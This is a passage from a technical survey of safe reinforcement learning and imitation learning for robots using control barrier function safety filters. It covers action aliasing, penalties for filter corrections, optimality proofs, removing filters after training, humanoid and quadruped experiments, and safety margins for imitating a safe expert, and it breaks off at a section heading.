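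Capone and colleagues tested the algorithm on a cruise control and a quadcopter in simulation. It kept both safe without earlier measurements or a model of the dynamics, but the filter did have a valid barrier function. For the car, that means knowing before the first measurement roughly how hard it can brake.

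## How the filter changes what the policy learns

A safety filter changes the data the policy learns from. When the filter corrects an action, the robot executes a different action from the one the policy proposed, and the reward depends on the executed action. RL-CBF handled this by adding past corrections to the policy's proposal. A simpler approach is to leave the policy's output unchanged and choose whether the learning algorithm should evaluate the proposed action or the executed one.

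### Filtering the environment or the policy

Most of the algorithms in this section are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic typically estimates Q(x, u), the total future reward from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterward. Training then shifts the actor's actions in the direction that increases Q.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of fitting a filter into this loop. If the filter is part of the environment, the actor controls a machine that happens to respond to "3 m/s" by driving at 1 m/s. The critic should then value the nominal action, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic should value the executed action, and the actor's update has to pass through the filter by the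 chain rule:

∂Q/∂u_nom = ∂Q/∂u_exec · ∂u_exec/∂u_nom.

The last factor is the sensitivity of the filter's output to its input. Computing it requires differentiating the quadratic program's solution at every update.

A common mixture of the two trains the critic on executed actions but trains the actor to maximise the critic's value at nominal actions. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the actor then relies on the critic's values for actions on which the critic never trains. Half a metre from the wall, such a critic has been trained only on speeds up to 1 m/s, so its value for 3 m/s is an extrapolation.

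Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in the two consistent designs. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that values only the state, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), every update is also identical. The updates differ when the policy is deterministic and the critic takes the action as an input.

### When many proposals become one action

Half a metre from the wall, the filter changes every proposed speed from 1 to 3 m/s to 1 m/s. These proposals all lead to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Suppose 0.5 m/s would give a higher reward. A policy that proposes 2 m/s can't learn this from small changes to its proposal, because the filter still changes a slightly lower speed to 1 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

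With several action components, only part of the signal disappears. For a single active constraint, the sensitivity of the filter is

∂u_exec/∂u_nom = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², with a = L_g h(x)ᵀ.

This matrix cancels any change along a, the direction in which the filter corrects, and keeps changes perpendicular to it. A drone heading for a wall can still learn to steer sideways, but not to slow down. With only one motor, there is no perpendicular direction, so the sensitivity is zero.

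The calculation includes this zero exactly when the filter is part of the policy. If the filter is instead part of the environment, the critic has to learn from data that Q is flat. A neural network that smooths over the corner between safe and unsafe proposals leaves some slope, so a slightly inaccurate critic can be an advantage. Markgraf and colleagues tested both designs on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. Their filters used precomputed invariant sets or collision limits instead of barrier functions, but also projected each proposal to the nearest safe action. Making the filter part of the environment gave clearly better results on a quadrotor, a building's energy management and a navigation task, and slightly worse ones on a pendulum. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

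Kushwaha and Biron found that the critic's smoothing can also fail. They made the filter part of the environment and trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a random policy, on CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. Four of ten runs never learned the task and ended with returns between 8 and 32, while the others ended at about 136. In a failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned the task.

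### Charging for corrections

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w·‖(u_nom − u_exec)/Δ‖².

Here Δ is half the width of each action's permitted range, the division is component by component, and w is a weight. If the wall robot's speed can range from −3 to 3 m/s and w = 0.3, then proposing 3 m/s at a limit of 1 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.13, and proposing 2 m/s incurs 0.03. The value is no longer flat, and its slope moves the policy back towards actions that the filter does not change. With this weight, all four stalled CartPole runs recovered to returns between 134 and 137 without violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially. The choice of critic still mattered, as one run in ten stalled when the penalty was combined with a critic trained on executed actions.

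Kushwaha and Biron take the penalty from *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2025) and add the scaling by Δ. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop the agent from relying on the filter, and tested it in simulation and on real quadrotors. Markgraf and colleagues trace the general idea of penalizing corrections back to work from 2021.

In theory, the penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best. A policy that proposes 1 m/s earns the same reward as one that proposes 3 m/s and is cut back to 1 m/s by the filter, but without being penalised. But a policy that adds random noise to its actions will sometimes overshoot the limit, so the penalty pushes it away from the boundary. This matters when the best route runs along the boundary. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the shortest path passes close to the obstacles,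 the penalty slightly lowered A2C's return. On the pendulum, large penalty weights lowered the return considerably.

A penalty in the reward cannot remove the zero sensitivity that arises when the filter is inside the policy. One fix adds the squared correction to the actor's loss, which moves the proposed action to the boundary of the safe actions but no further. Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposed action, which can move that action into the interior. The second critic worked better on three of the four tasks, and the simpler loss worked better on the fourth, navigation. With the better of these fixes, putting the filter in the policy matched or beat putting it in the environment with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

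### Does filtering cost performance?

Even if learning succeeds, a filter that is too restrictive might rule out the best behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter leaves the best behaviour available. In the paper, an action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set, where failure is still avoidable. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and passes every safe action unchanged.

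The theorem has three parts, all of which treat the perfect filter as part of the environment. First, the system stays in the maximal safe set throughout training, whatever actions the policy proposes. Second, a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. Third, if a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment and is run through the same filter, it is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

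A perfect filter never alters a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same return with or without the filter. Conversely, any policy combined with the filter is safe. Safe policies and filtered policies can therefore achieve the same set of returns, with the same maximum, which is why the third claim holds.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already used the same two-way comparison to show that the best policies in a wrapped environment are the best safe policies in the original one, although Oh and colleagues present their proof as the first of its kind. They add a definition of safety based on the maximal safe set, so "best safe policy" means best among all policies that never fail.

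The theorem holds if every episode starts in the maximal safe set, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time. It covers the end result of training but doesn't bound how long training takes. The stalled CartPole runs don't contradict it, because SAC with neural networks isn't generally guaranteed to converge.

A barrier filter is usually not perfect in this sense. Suppose the wall robot has to fetch something 10 cm from the wall, starting at 50 cm, with a top speed of 3 m/s. With direct velocity control, a perfect filter would let it drive at full speed and arrive in 0.13 seconds. The barrier condition u ≤ 2h slows it down, so the trip takes 0.8 seconds. The argument behind the theorem still works, but only for policies that obey the barrier condition, so the learner can reach the best return among those. A larger α, or a barrier that covers more of the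 maximal safe set, narrows the gap to a perfect filter.

Oh and colleagues used two learned reachability-based filters on a simulated two-wheel-drive car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The car either drove to a goal among four pillars or circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Both filters relied on a fallback policy trained with reinforcement learning to avoid failure. The value-based filter used a neural network to assess whether the situation was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a stop without a violation.

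Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some because its network was only approximately right, but it had fewer than unfiltered SAC or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. On the goal task, both filtered learners matched unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return, probably because it wasted less time on unsafe attempts. These results support the theorem, but the rollout-based filter could test each action in a simulator before taking it, which a real robot cannot do.

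### Robots that stop for good

Adding a filter to a controller designed without one can prevent the robot from completing its task. Suppose a robot controls its velocity in the plane and always heads straight for its goal at 1 m/s, with a round pillar directly in the way. Let h be the distance to the pillar and α be 2 per second. The nominal action points straight at the pillar, and the filter can only correct it along the same line. From half a metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 2h but never turns the robot. The robot creeps towards the pillar without ever touching it or reaching the goal. The barrier guarantee holds throughout because it only concerns safety.

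Control engineers call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. At the round pillar it is unstable. If the robot is slightly to one side, the nominal action has a small sideways component that the filter does not change, so the robot slides around the pillar. In front of a wide, flat obstacle, the sideways component moves the robot from either side toward the point directly opposite the goal. This equilibrium is stable, so robots from a region of starting positions end up there. A round pillar can also have a stable equilibrium if the nominal controller corrects errors more strongly in one direction than in another.

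In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) try to remove the stable equilibria by adjusting the controller and the filter together. They simulate many runs and tune the gains of a linear controller, the constant in α, and the weights that determine which correction counts as smallest. The objective penalises distance from the goal during the run and at its end. Each update must also keep the nominal controller stable, so that it would reach the goal without obstacles.

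With a single round obstacle, the initial controller had one stable undesired equilibrium, which training made unstable. A linear controller cannot do better there, because some starting positions lead the robot around the left side and others around the right, and it gets stuck if it starts on the dividing line. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the controller had three stable undesired equilibria before training and none afterwards, and every sampled run reached the goal. Chen and colleagues tested only simulated robots that move in a plane and whose velocity is controlled directly.

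A reinforcement learner that trains with the filter in its environment can learn to solve the same problem from experience. A robot earns no reward for progress while it is stuck at a pillar, so it can learn to turn early. But the policy has then adapted to this particular filter, and it is unclear how it would behave without it.

### Taking the filter away

Removing the filter after training saves computing time on the robot and avoids having to evaluate h at every step, which requires a good estimate of where the obstacles are.

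A policy trained only behind a filter may never learn to avoid unsafe states. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal in a 1.5 m square arena with one obstacle. The robot reached the goal with the filter on but drove through the obstacle when the filter was off. The critic had wrongly assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle because the robot had never entered them during training.

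Guerrier and colleagues then gradually phased out the filter during training. They executed a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's, and reduced the filter's weight to zero. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and it could do both without the filter. But it has to be exposed to collisions late in training, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a real robot. In a third version, they never applied the filter's action and only penalised the policy for deviating from it near the obstacle, and the policy learned neither part of the task.

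### Filter and reward together in CBF-RL

*CBF-RL* uses both a filter and a penalty during training, then deploys the policy without the filter. Its nominal model is q̇ = v, where q is a position and v is the velocity that the policy proposes. The barrier condition is ∇h·v ≥ −αh, and the closed-form filter from the first section gives the executed velocity v_safe. This filter needs no solver, which matters when 4,096 simulated robots are training in parallel.

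The reward gains the term

r_cbf = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Both parts are zero when the proposal satisfies the barrier condition and negative otherwise, so the term is purely a penalty. For the wall robot at half a metre with σ = 0.5 m/s, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 for a proposal of 1.2 m/s and 2 + 1 = 3 for 3 m/s. The exponential part levels off at −1, so on its own it would be nearly as flat as an aliased critic for proposals far past the limit. The first part keeps a constant slope however large the violation.

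The filter uses the continuous-time condition, but the simulator moves in steps of Δt. A theorem bounds the resulting error. A first-order expansion gives

h(q + Δt·v) = h(q) + Δt·∇h·v + R,

where R is the remainder due to the curvature of h. Inserting the barrier condition shows that h at the next step is at least (1 − αΔt)·h − |R|. If μ is the largest |R| along the way, the errors add up to at most μ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) with ρ = 1 − αΔt, and so

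h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k·h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt).

The theorem requires 0 ≤ 1 − αΔt < 1 and a closed, bounded region that the simulated robot never leaves. Since μ shrinks faster than Δt, the last term goes to zero as the steps get shorter. For a flat wall, R is zero, and the result is the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = αΔt. For a robot confined to a circle of radius 1 m, with h = 1 − ‖q‖², speeds up to 1 m/s, α = 2 per second and steps of 0.01 s, the bound allows an overshoot of up to 2.5 mm.

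The theorem covers a point that moves exactly as commanded, with a smooth h, so it does not cover a humanoid's legs. Even the accompanying navigation test does not meet the smoothness condition, because its h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally close.

In that test, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. These are the success rates over 1,000 test environments:

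| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained only with the filter did worse than one trained with no protection, which fits Guerrier and colleagues' result. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is eight environments in a thousand, too small to credit to the filter. With random noise of 20% of the top speed added to the motion, the gap grew to 91.7% against 87.6%, so filtering during training may make the policy more robust. The team reports one figure for each variant and no spread over repeated training runs. The reward term alone worked here but failed for Guerrier and colleagues, possibly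 because this robot also earned a reward for every bit of progress towards the goal.

Removing the filter from the best policy raised the number of failures from 10 to 73. A policy without its filter has no barrier guarantee, because the proof requires the executed action to satisfy the condition in every state, and only the filter enforced this. Training only discourages violations on average over the states the policy visits. A rare violation barely lowers the average reward, and the network could output anything in a state unlike any in training. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor policies, trained with a correction penalty, came closer to staying safe without the filter, with a measured average of at most 2.1% unsafe episodes in any task.

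The hardware tests ran the policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. For obstacles, the barrier function h was the distance between a circle around the robot and one around the obstacle. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed its velocity to avoid them even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, so that the robot would not catch its toe. The policy climbed stairs without vision, using measurements of the robot's own joints and motion. A run-time filter would have needed additional sensors to compute h on the stairs, whereas the position of every riser is available in simulation.

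The robot climbed 14 cm wooden steps and two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The team does not report the number of trials or the success rates. It also changed other reward terms for the stairs, including those for foot clearance and contact force, so the comparison may not isolate the barrier's effect.

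### Training with a filter that stays

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead keep the same filter in training and deployment. In their test, two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots compete on a 5.2 m by 3 m field to be the first to reach each other's end line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The filter is first trained against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. Its barrier is a neural network that scores a state and an action together. At each step, the filter searches near the proposed action for one that the network rates as safe, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The playing policies then train against each other with the filter in the environment. They receive no penalty for corrections and no description of the filter.

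Wu and colleagues extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to such games. If both filters are perfect and neither player can gain by changing policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. As before, this is because a perfect filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so any better safe policy would also have been available in the filtered game.

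To separate the filter's effect from the effect of training with it, they also added the finished filter to policies trained without one. The comparison below includes two of the four baselines. One ends the episode at a violation, and the other adjusts a penalty to keep violations within a set limit. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Policy | Wins, symmetric game | Safe episodes | Wins, attack and defence | Safe episodes |
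|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ends at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adjusted penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made all four baselines safer but barely changed how often they won. In the attack-and-defence game, three of the four won less often, by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter kept interrupting these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions. The policy trained with the filter had learned tactics that rarely triggered it. That policy's safety rate was about 90%, so the learned filter is far from the perfect one in the theorem, although the measure also appears to count collisions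 that the opponent caused.

On a real robot playing against a person, the policy trained with the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defences. The best baseline succeeded in five attacks and six defences. Ten trials are too few to separate these results, and the baselines ran without a filter, so the hardware test doesn't show how much of the difference came from training with the filter.

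## Imitating an expert that is already safe

Removing a policy's safety filter after training also removes its safety guarantee. Imitation learning can provide a guarantee without a filter at run time. If a safe controller already exists, a network can learn to copy it, and the copy is also safe if it is close enough to the original in the states that matter for safety.

Imitating a safe controller makes sense when that controller can't run on the robot itself. A CBF-QP needs the state to evaluate the barrier function h, but a car on the road may have only a camera. A simulator supplies the exact state, so engineers can run the expert there, record each camera image with the expert's action, and train a network that maps images directly to actions.

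### Why small errors compound

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. A network learns to map the observations in the expert's recordings to the expert's actions with the smallest average error.

Unlike an error in most prediction tasks, a policy's error changes its next input. The new state may lie outside the training data and cause a larger error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps, because after one mistake every later action may be wrong. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and a run has 1,000 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound allows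 100. DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states that the copy reaches, reduces the growth from T² to T if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

The bound counts mistakes, which suits a choice between a few discrete actions. A steering angle is never exactly right, so the outcome depends on whether small deviations grow. If each step amplifies a deviation by 5%, then 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 m after 200. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this exponential growth can occur even in a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The proof uses two systems whose recordings the learner can't tell apart. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, so a copy that matches the recordings makes one of the two unstable.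 In a simulation of such a system, a policy that always output zero ended up with smaller errors than every learned policy.

This result covers copies that are smooth and deterministic, or whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. If the system is unstable without control, exponential error growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavioural cloning works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. One way to spread them is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include corrections of small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding this noise prevents exponential error growth if the system is stable under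 the expert. If the system is stable even without control, the copy can instead predict several actions at once and execute them without measuring the state in between.

The expert's stability also affects how many demonstrations the copy needs. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, derive a number that is sufficient when the copy is as stable as the expert. It grows as

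T^(2a(1 − 1/a²)) / ε^(2a),

where ε is now the permitted imitation error summed over the run, and a ≥ 1 describes how quickly nearby paths converge under the expert. If they converge exponentially, a is 1, the length of the run drops out, and halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. At a = 2 it takes 16 times as many, and the number also grows with T³. Tu and colleagues note that a small imitation error keeps the values of a barrier function close to the expert's. However, their bound is an average over starting states, so the copy might still crash from a few of them.

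### An expert with a margin

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, avoid the problem by requiring only that the copy stay in the safe set, not that it follow the expert's path. Since a system can leave the set only through its boundary, the copy has to be accurate only there.

Suppose the expert for the wall robot obeys u ≤ 2h − 0.2, which is the usual barrier condition with a margin of 0.2 m/s. A copy whose speed is always within 0.2 m/s of the expert's then obeys u ≤ 2h. It may take a different path and stop in a different place, but it never hits the wall.

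For general systems, the expert is the Tunable Robust Optimization Program (TR-OP), which Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, developed for a four-legged robot. It is a CBF-QP with three extra terms:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u − φ‖L_g h(x)‖² − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term with φ comes from input-to-state safety (ISSf) and covers errors in the action. The other two come from *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), which designed them for controllers with inaccurate state estimates. A copy resembles such a controller because, between training samples, it acts roughly as the expert would at the nearest sample, as if its state estimate were off by the distance to that sample. The constant a covers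 the resulting change in the drift and in h, and b‖u‖ covers the change in the effect of the action, which matters more for strong actions. The term b‖u‖ also turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, but this adds no computation on the robot because the expert runs only while generating training data.

### What the copy has to satisfy

Cosner and colleagues call a copy "CBF-compliant" if it meets three conditions:

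- Every point on the boundary of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a training sample.
- At every sample, the copy's action differs from the expert's by at most M.
- Within a distance r₂ of the boundary, the copy's action changes by at most S times the distance between two states.

The number S is a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. It describes the camera and the network together, so it limits how much the copy's action can change when the robot moves slightly.

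The theorem also requires a smooth h whose gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary, and Lipschitz constants for the terms in the expert's constraint. The proof starts with any state x within r₂ of the boundary. Some boundary point lies within r₂ of x, and some sample x₁ lies within r₁ of that point, so x₁ is within r = r₁ + r₂ of x.

At x₁, the expert's action u₁ satisfies the tightened condition:

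L_f h(x₁) + L_g h(x₁)u₁ ≥ −α(h(x₁)) + φ‖L_g h(x₁)‖² + a + b‖u₁‖.

Now imagine the same action u₁ at x instead. Every term that depends on the state changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times r. If a is at least r times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and φ‖L_g h‖², and b is at least r times that of L_g h, they absorb all these changes. What remains is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u₁ ≥ −α(h(x)) + φ‖L_g h(x)‖².

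The copy doesn't take exactly the action u₁ at x. At the sample, its action is within M of u₁, and between the sample and x it changes by at most S·r. The total action error is therefore at most D = S·r + M. If z stands for ‖L_g h(x)‖, this error lowers ḣ by at most D·z, so under the copy

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + φz² − Dz.

Completing the square gives φz² − Dz = φ(z − D/(2φ))² − D²/(4φ). The squared term is never negative, and hence

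ḣ ≥ −α(h) − D²/(4φ).

The right-hand side is zero at h = α⁻¹(−D²/(4φ)), so h can't fall any further there. By Nagumo's condition, the enlarged safe set

h ≥ α⁻¹(−D²/(4φ))

is forward invariant. The argument works only within r₂ of the original boundary, so the boundary of the enlarged set has to lie in that band. A larger φ moves it closer.

Cosner and colleagues state the result with 2φ in place of 4φ, which gives a correct but looser bound. If φ = 2, α(h) = h, the sensitivity S is 5, the distance r is 0.02 and the error M is 0.1, then D = 5 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.2. Their formula then gives h ≥ −0.04/4 = −0.01, while using 4φ gives h ≥ −0.04/8 = −0.005.

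This theorem is consistent with the result on exponential growth because it allows the copy's path to move away from the expert's at any rate. Near the boundary, where the training data cover every direction of approach, the copy turns the system back. The data also differ, because Simchowitz and colleagues consider recordings of the expert's own runs, whereas Cosner and colleagues place the expert at chosen states all around the boundary.

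### Where the margin is too large or too small

The overshoot in the example can occur only where the action has little effect on h, because the margin φz² exceeds the possible loss Dz wherever z is above D/φ = 0.1. The worst case is z = 0.05, where the margin is 0.005 and the loss can be 0.01.

Where the action has a strong effect, the margin is needlessly large. For the wall robot, z is 1 everywhere, so φ = 2 lowers the speed limit by 2 m/s. With α(h) = h, the expert's condition is u ≤ h − 2 even without a and b, so the robot never comes closer than 2 m to the wall.

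In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) propose a better-shaped margin, γ₁z + γ₂z². Its linear part grows in the same way as the loss, so the original safe set stays invariant for action errors up to γ₁. The quadratic part limits the overshoot for larger errors. The paper doesn't discuss imitation, but its margin fits into the proof above, otherwise unchanged, if *a* also covers how the new margin varies with the state. With γ₁ = 0.2 and a very small γ₂, the copy in the example would keep h ≥ 0, and the wall robot's expert would stop about 20 cm from the wall instead of 2 m, again not counting *a* and *b*.

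### Are the conditions realistic?

The copy receives an image instead of the state. If two states produce the same image, the copy takes the same action in both. If the expert's actions in these states differ by 1, then M can't be less than 0.5, however long the network trains. A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, so Cosner and colleagues gave their network the angular velocity as a second input. Dean and colleagues require that some function recover the state from the measurement, but for imitation the image only has to determine the expert's action. Two opposite points on a symmetrical racetrack may look the same, but this isn't a problem if the expert takes the same action at both.

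The image must also be a fixed function of the state. The same position produces a different image at dusk or with another car in view, and none of the three conditions covers how the copy responds to that image. An object that suddenly appears from behind a corner can make S very large even in good light.

S is hard to determine for a deep network. Comparing the actions in many pairs of nearby states gives only a lower bound, and multiplying together the largest possible amplification of each layer gives an upper bound that is usually too high to be useful. The guaranteed set depends strongly on S. In the example, increasing S from 5 to 50 expands the set from h ≥ −0.01 to h ≥ −0.30. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that exact Lipschitz constants may be impractical to find and use.

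Lipschitz constants also determine a and b, and the resulting values can be too cautious to be useful. When Cosner, Tucker and colleagues estimated a and b this way for a simulated four-legged robot walking between obstacles, the robot stayed safe but failed to make progress towards its goal. They then had a person compare runs and label them as safe or unsafe, and used the answers to tune the parameters. The preferred setting had a b of 0.015 instead of 0.485, and the robot got through the obstacles, but they gave up the theoretical guarantee and accepted minor violations during tuning.

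If b is large, the expert may have no permitted action. Wherever ‖L_g h‖ is no larger than b, a stronger action doesn't help, as in the cone program of Castañeda and colleagues, so the system's drift alone has to satisfy the condition with the full margin. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that a measurement-robust barrier of this kind may not exist even where an ordinary CBF does. A slack variable would keep the program solvable, but the expert's data would then include actions that lack the margin the proof relies on.

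The engineer also has to choose φ before training, but the value the theorem needs depends on S and M, which are known only after training. If the chosen φ is too small, the engineer has to raise it, which changes the expert, the training data and the copy. A larger φ also requires a larger a.

### Sampling the boundary

The number of samples needed to cover the boundary of a safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the state. For a cube-shaped safe set with sides of length 1, a sample every 0.02 along each direction of the surface means 200 samples with two state variables, 15,000 with three, and 3.75 billion with six. AMBER-3M, the robot on the stepping stones, has ten state variables while it stands on one foot, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples. Even these grids become too coarse in higher dimensions,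 because the centre of each grid cell lies farther from its corners.

Recordings of ordinary operation can't replace the grid. An expert with a margin keeps away from the boundary, so its recordings would contain few or none of the required states. Someone has to put the system in those states and record the action the expert would take. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real car it means repeatedly placing the car at the edge of the track, facing a different direction each time.

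Cosner and colleagues also prove a version in which the samples cover both the boundary and the interior of the safe set. The guarantee is the same, and the copy may imitate the expert better away from the boundary.

### The pendulum and the car

Cosner and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations. In both, they used MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network, with an added layer that outputs actions. The complete network had about 3.4 million parameters.

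The pendulum had to stay inside an ellipse in angle and angular velocity that allowed a tilt of up to 45 degrees. The nominal controller pushed against the fall too weakly to stabilise the pendulum, so staying upright depended on the robust barrier condition. The expert used φ = 2 and α(h) = h, and the training samples lay 0.01 apart on the boundary of the ellipse. The car drove around an oval track, with forward speed and turning rate as its actions and the driver's view as its only input. Its safe set was a part of the track that varied with the car's heading, and a car pointing towards the centre line counted as safer. The expert for the car used φ = 0.5, α(h) = 10h, a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, with samples 0.1 apart.

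| | Pendulum | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Control rate | 100 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Length of each test run | 1 s | 3 s |
| Lowest h under the copy | 0.028 | 0.030 |

In tests that started from a grid of states in the safe set, the copies never left the set. In a separate 15-second run, the car's nominal controller left the safe set, while the expert and the copy stayed inside. The copies' paths differed visibly from the expert's, as the theory allows.

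For the car, Cosner and colleagues write that they chose parameters probably much smaller than the mathematical guarantee requires. We can estimate the gap from their formulas. The heading term alone makes the Lipschitz constant at least 1 for α(h) and at least 0.1 for L_g h. With samples spaced 0.1 apart, the proof therefore requires a to be at least 0.1 and b at least 0.01, which are 10 and 100 times the values they used. The position terms raise the requirement further. If the oval is more than one unit of length across, b would have to exceed 0.1. But when the car drives parallel to the edge of a straight, ‖L_g h‖ is exactly 0.1, so the expert would have no permitted action at the boundary there. On such a track, the car simulation would therefore have needed denser samples to meet the theorem's conditions.

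The pendulum came closer. Its a and b were Lipschitz constants multiplied by r₁, although the proof uses the larger distance r₁ + r₂. Cosner and colleagues don't report S or M for either network, so the lowest h can't be compared with the theorem's bound.

The tests were also fairly easy. The lowest value of h includes the starting states, so no run began closer to the boundary than h = 0.028, although the theorem's conditions apply at the boundary itself. Each run lasted one second, which is short for testing a claim about all future time, and the simulations had no delay between image and action. The experiments also didn't include a network trained to imitate an ordinary CBF-QP, so they don't show how much the expert's margin contributed. They do show that a network trained on the boundary can keep a simple system safe using images, even with less margin than the proof requires.

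### Certifying the copy instead

The guarantee can also come from the weights of the finished network, without any reference to a safe expert. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, do this for linear systems,

x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k,

with upper and lower limits on the state.

If the policy were linear too, we could check stability with a standard test, which is to find a positive definite matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step. V is then a Lyapunov function, and a system that starts in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 stays there and converges to zero. If the ellipsoid also fits within the state limits, the system never violates them.

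A neural network is linear except for its activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between its layers. Yin and colleagues use tanh and enclose it between two straight lines. For inputs v between −1 and 1, the output w = tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v, so

(w − 0.76v)(v − w) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. The state limits bound the inputs to the first layer, which bound the inputs to the next, and so on, so every activation has its own pair of lines. The certificate is a matrix inequality under which the change in V, plus a weighted sum of these products with nonnegative weights, is negative for all x and w. Every product is nonnegative for the network's actual activations, so V must decrease.

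A one-dimensional example shows why the range of the inputs matters. Suppose x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k and u_k = −0.8·tanh(x_k). If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is between 0.40 and 0.59 times the present one, so the interval is safe. Over the range from −5 to 5, the lower line bounding tanh has a slope of only 0.2, so the next state could be as much as 1.04 times the present one. The test correctly fails, because a state starting at x = 5 grows.

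For a fixed network, finding P is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. During training, the network's weights change too, so the problem is no longer convex. Yin and colleagues rewrite the inequality in new variables that make it convex again, and link these variables to the weights through an equation. Training then alternates between ordinary gradient steps on the weights, a convex program for the certificate, and an update that penalises any mismatch between the two. The objective favours both accurate imitation and a large ellipsoid.

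### What the certificates covered

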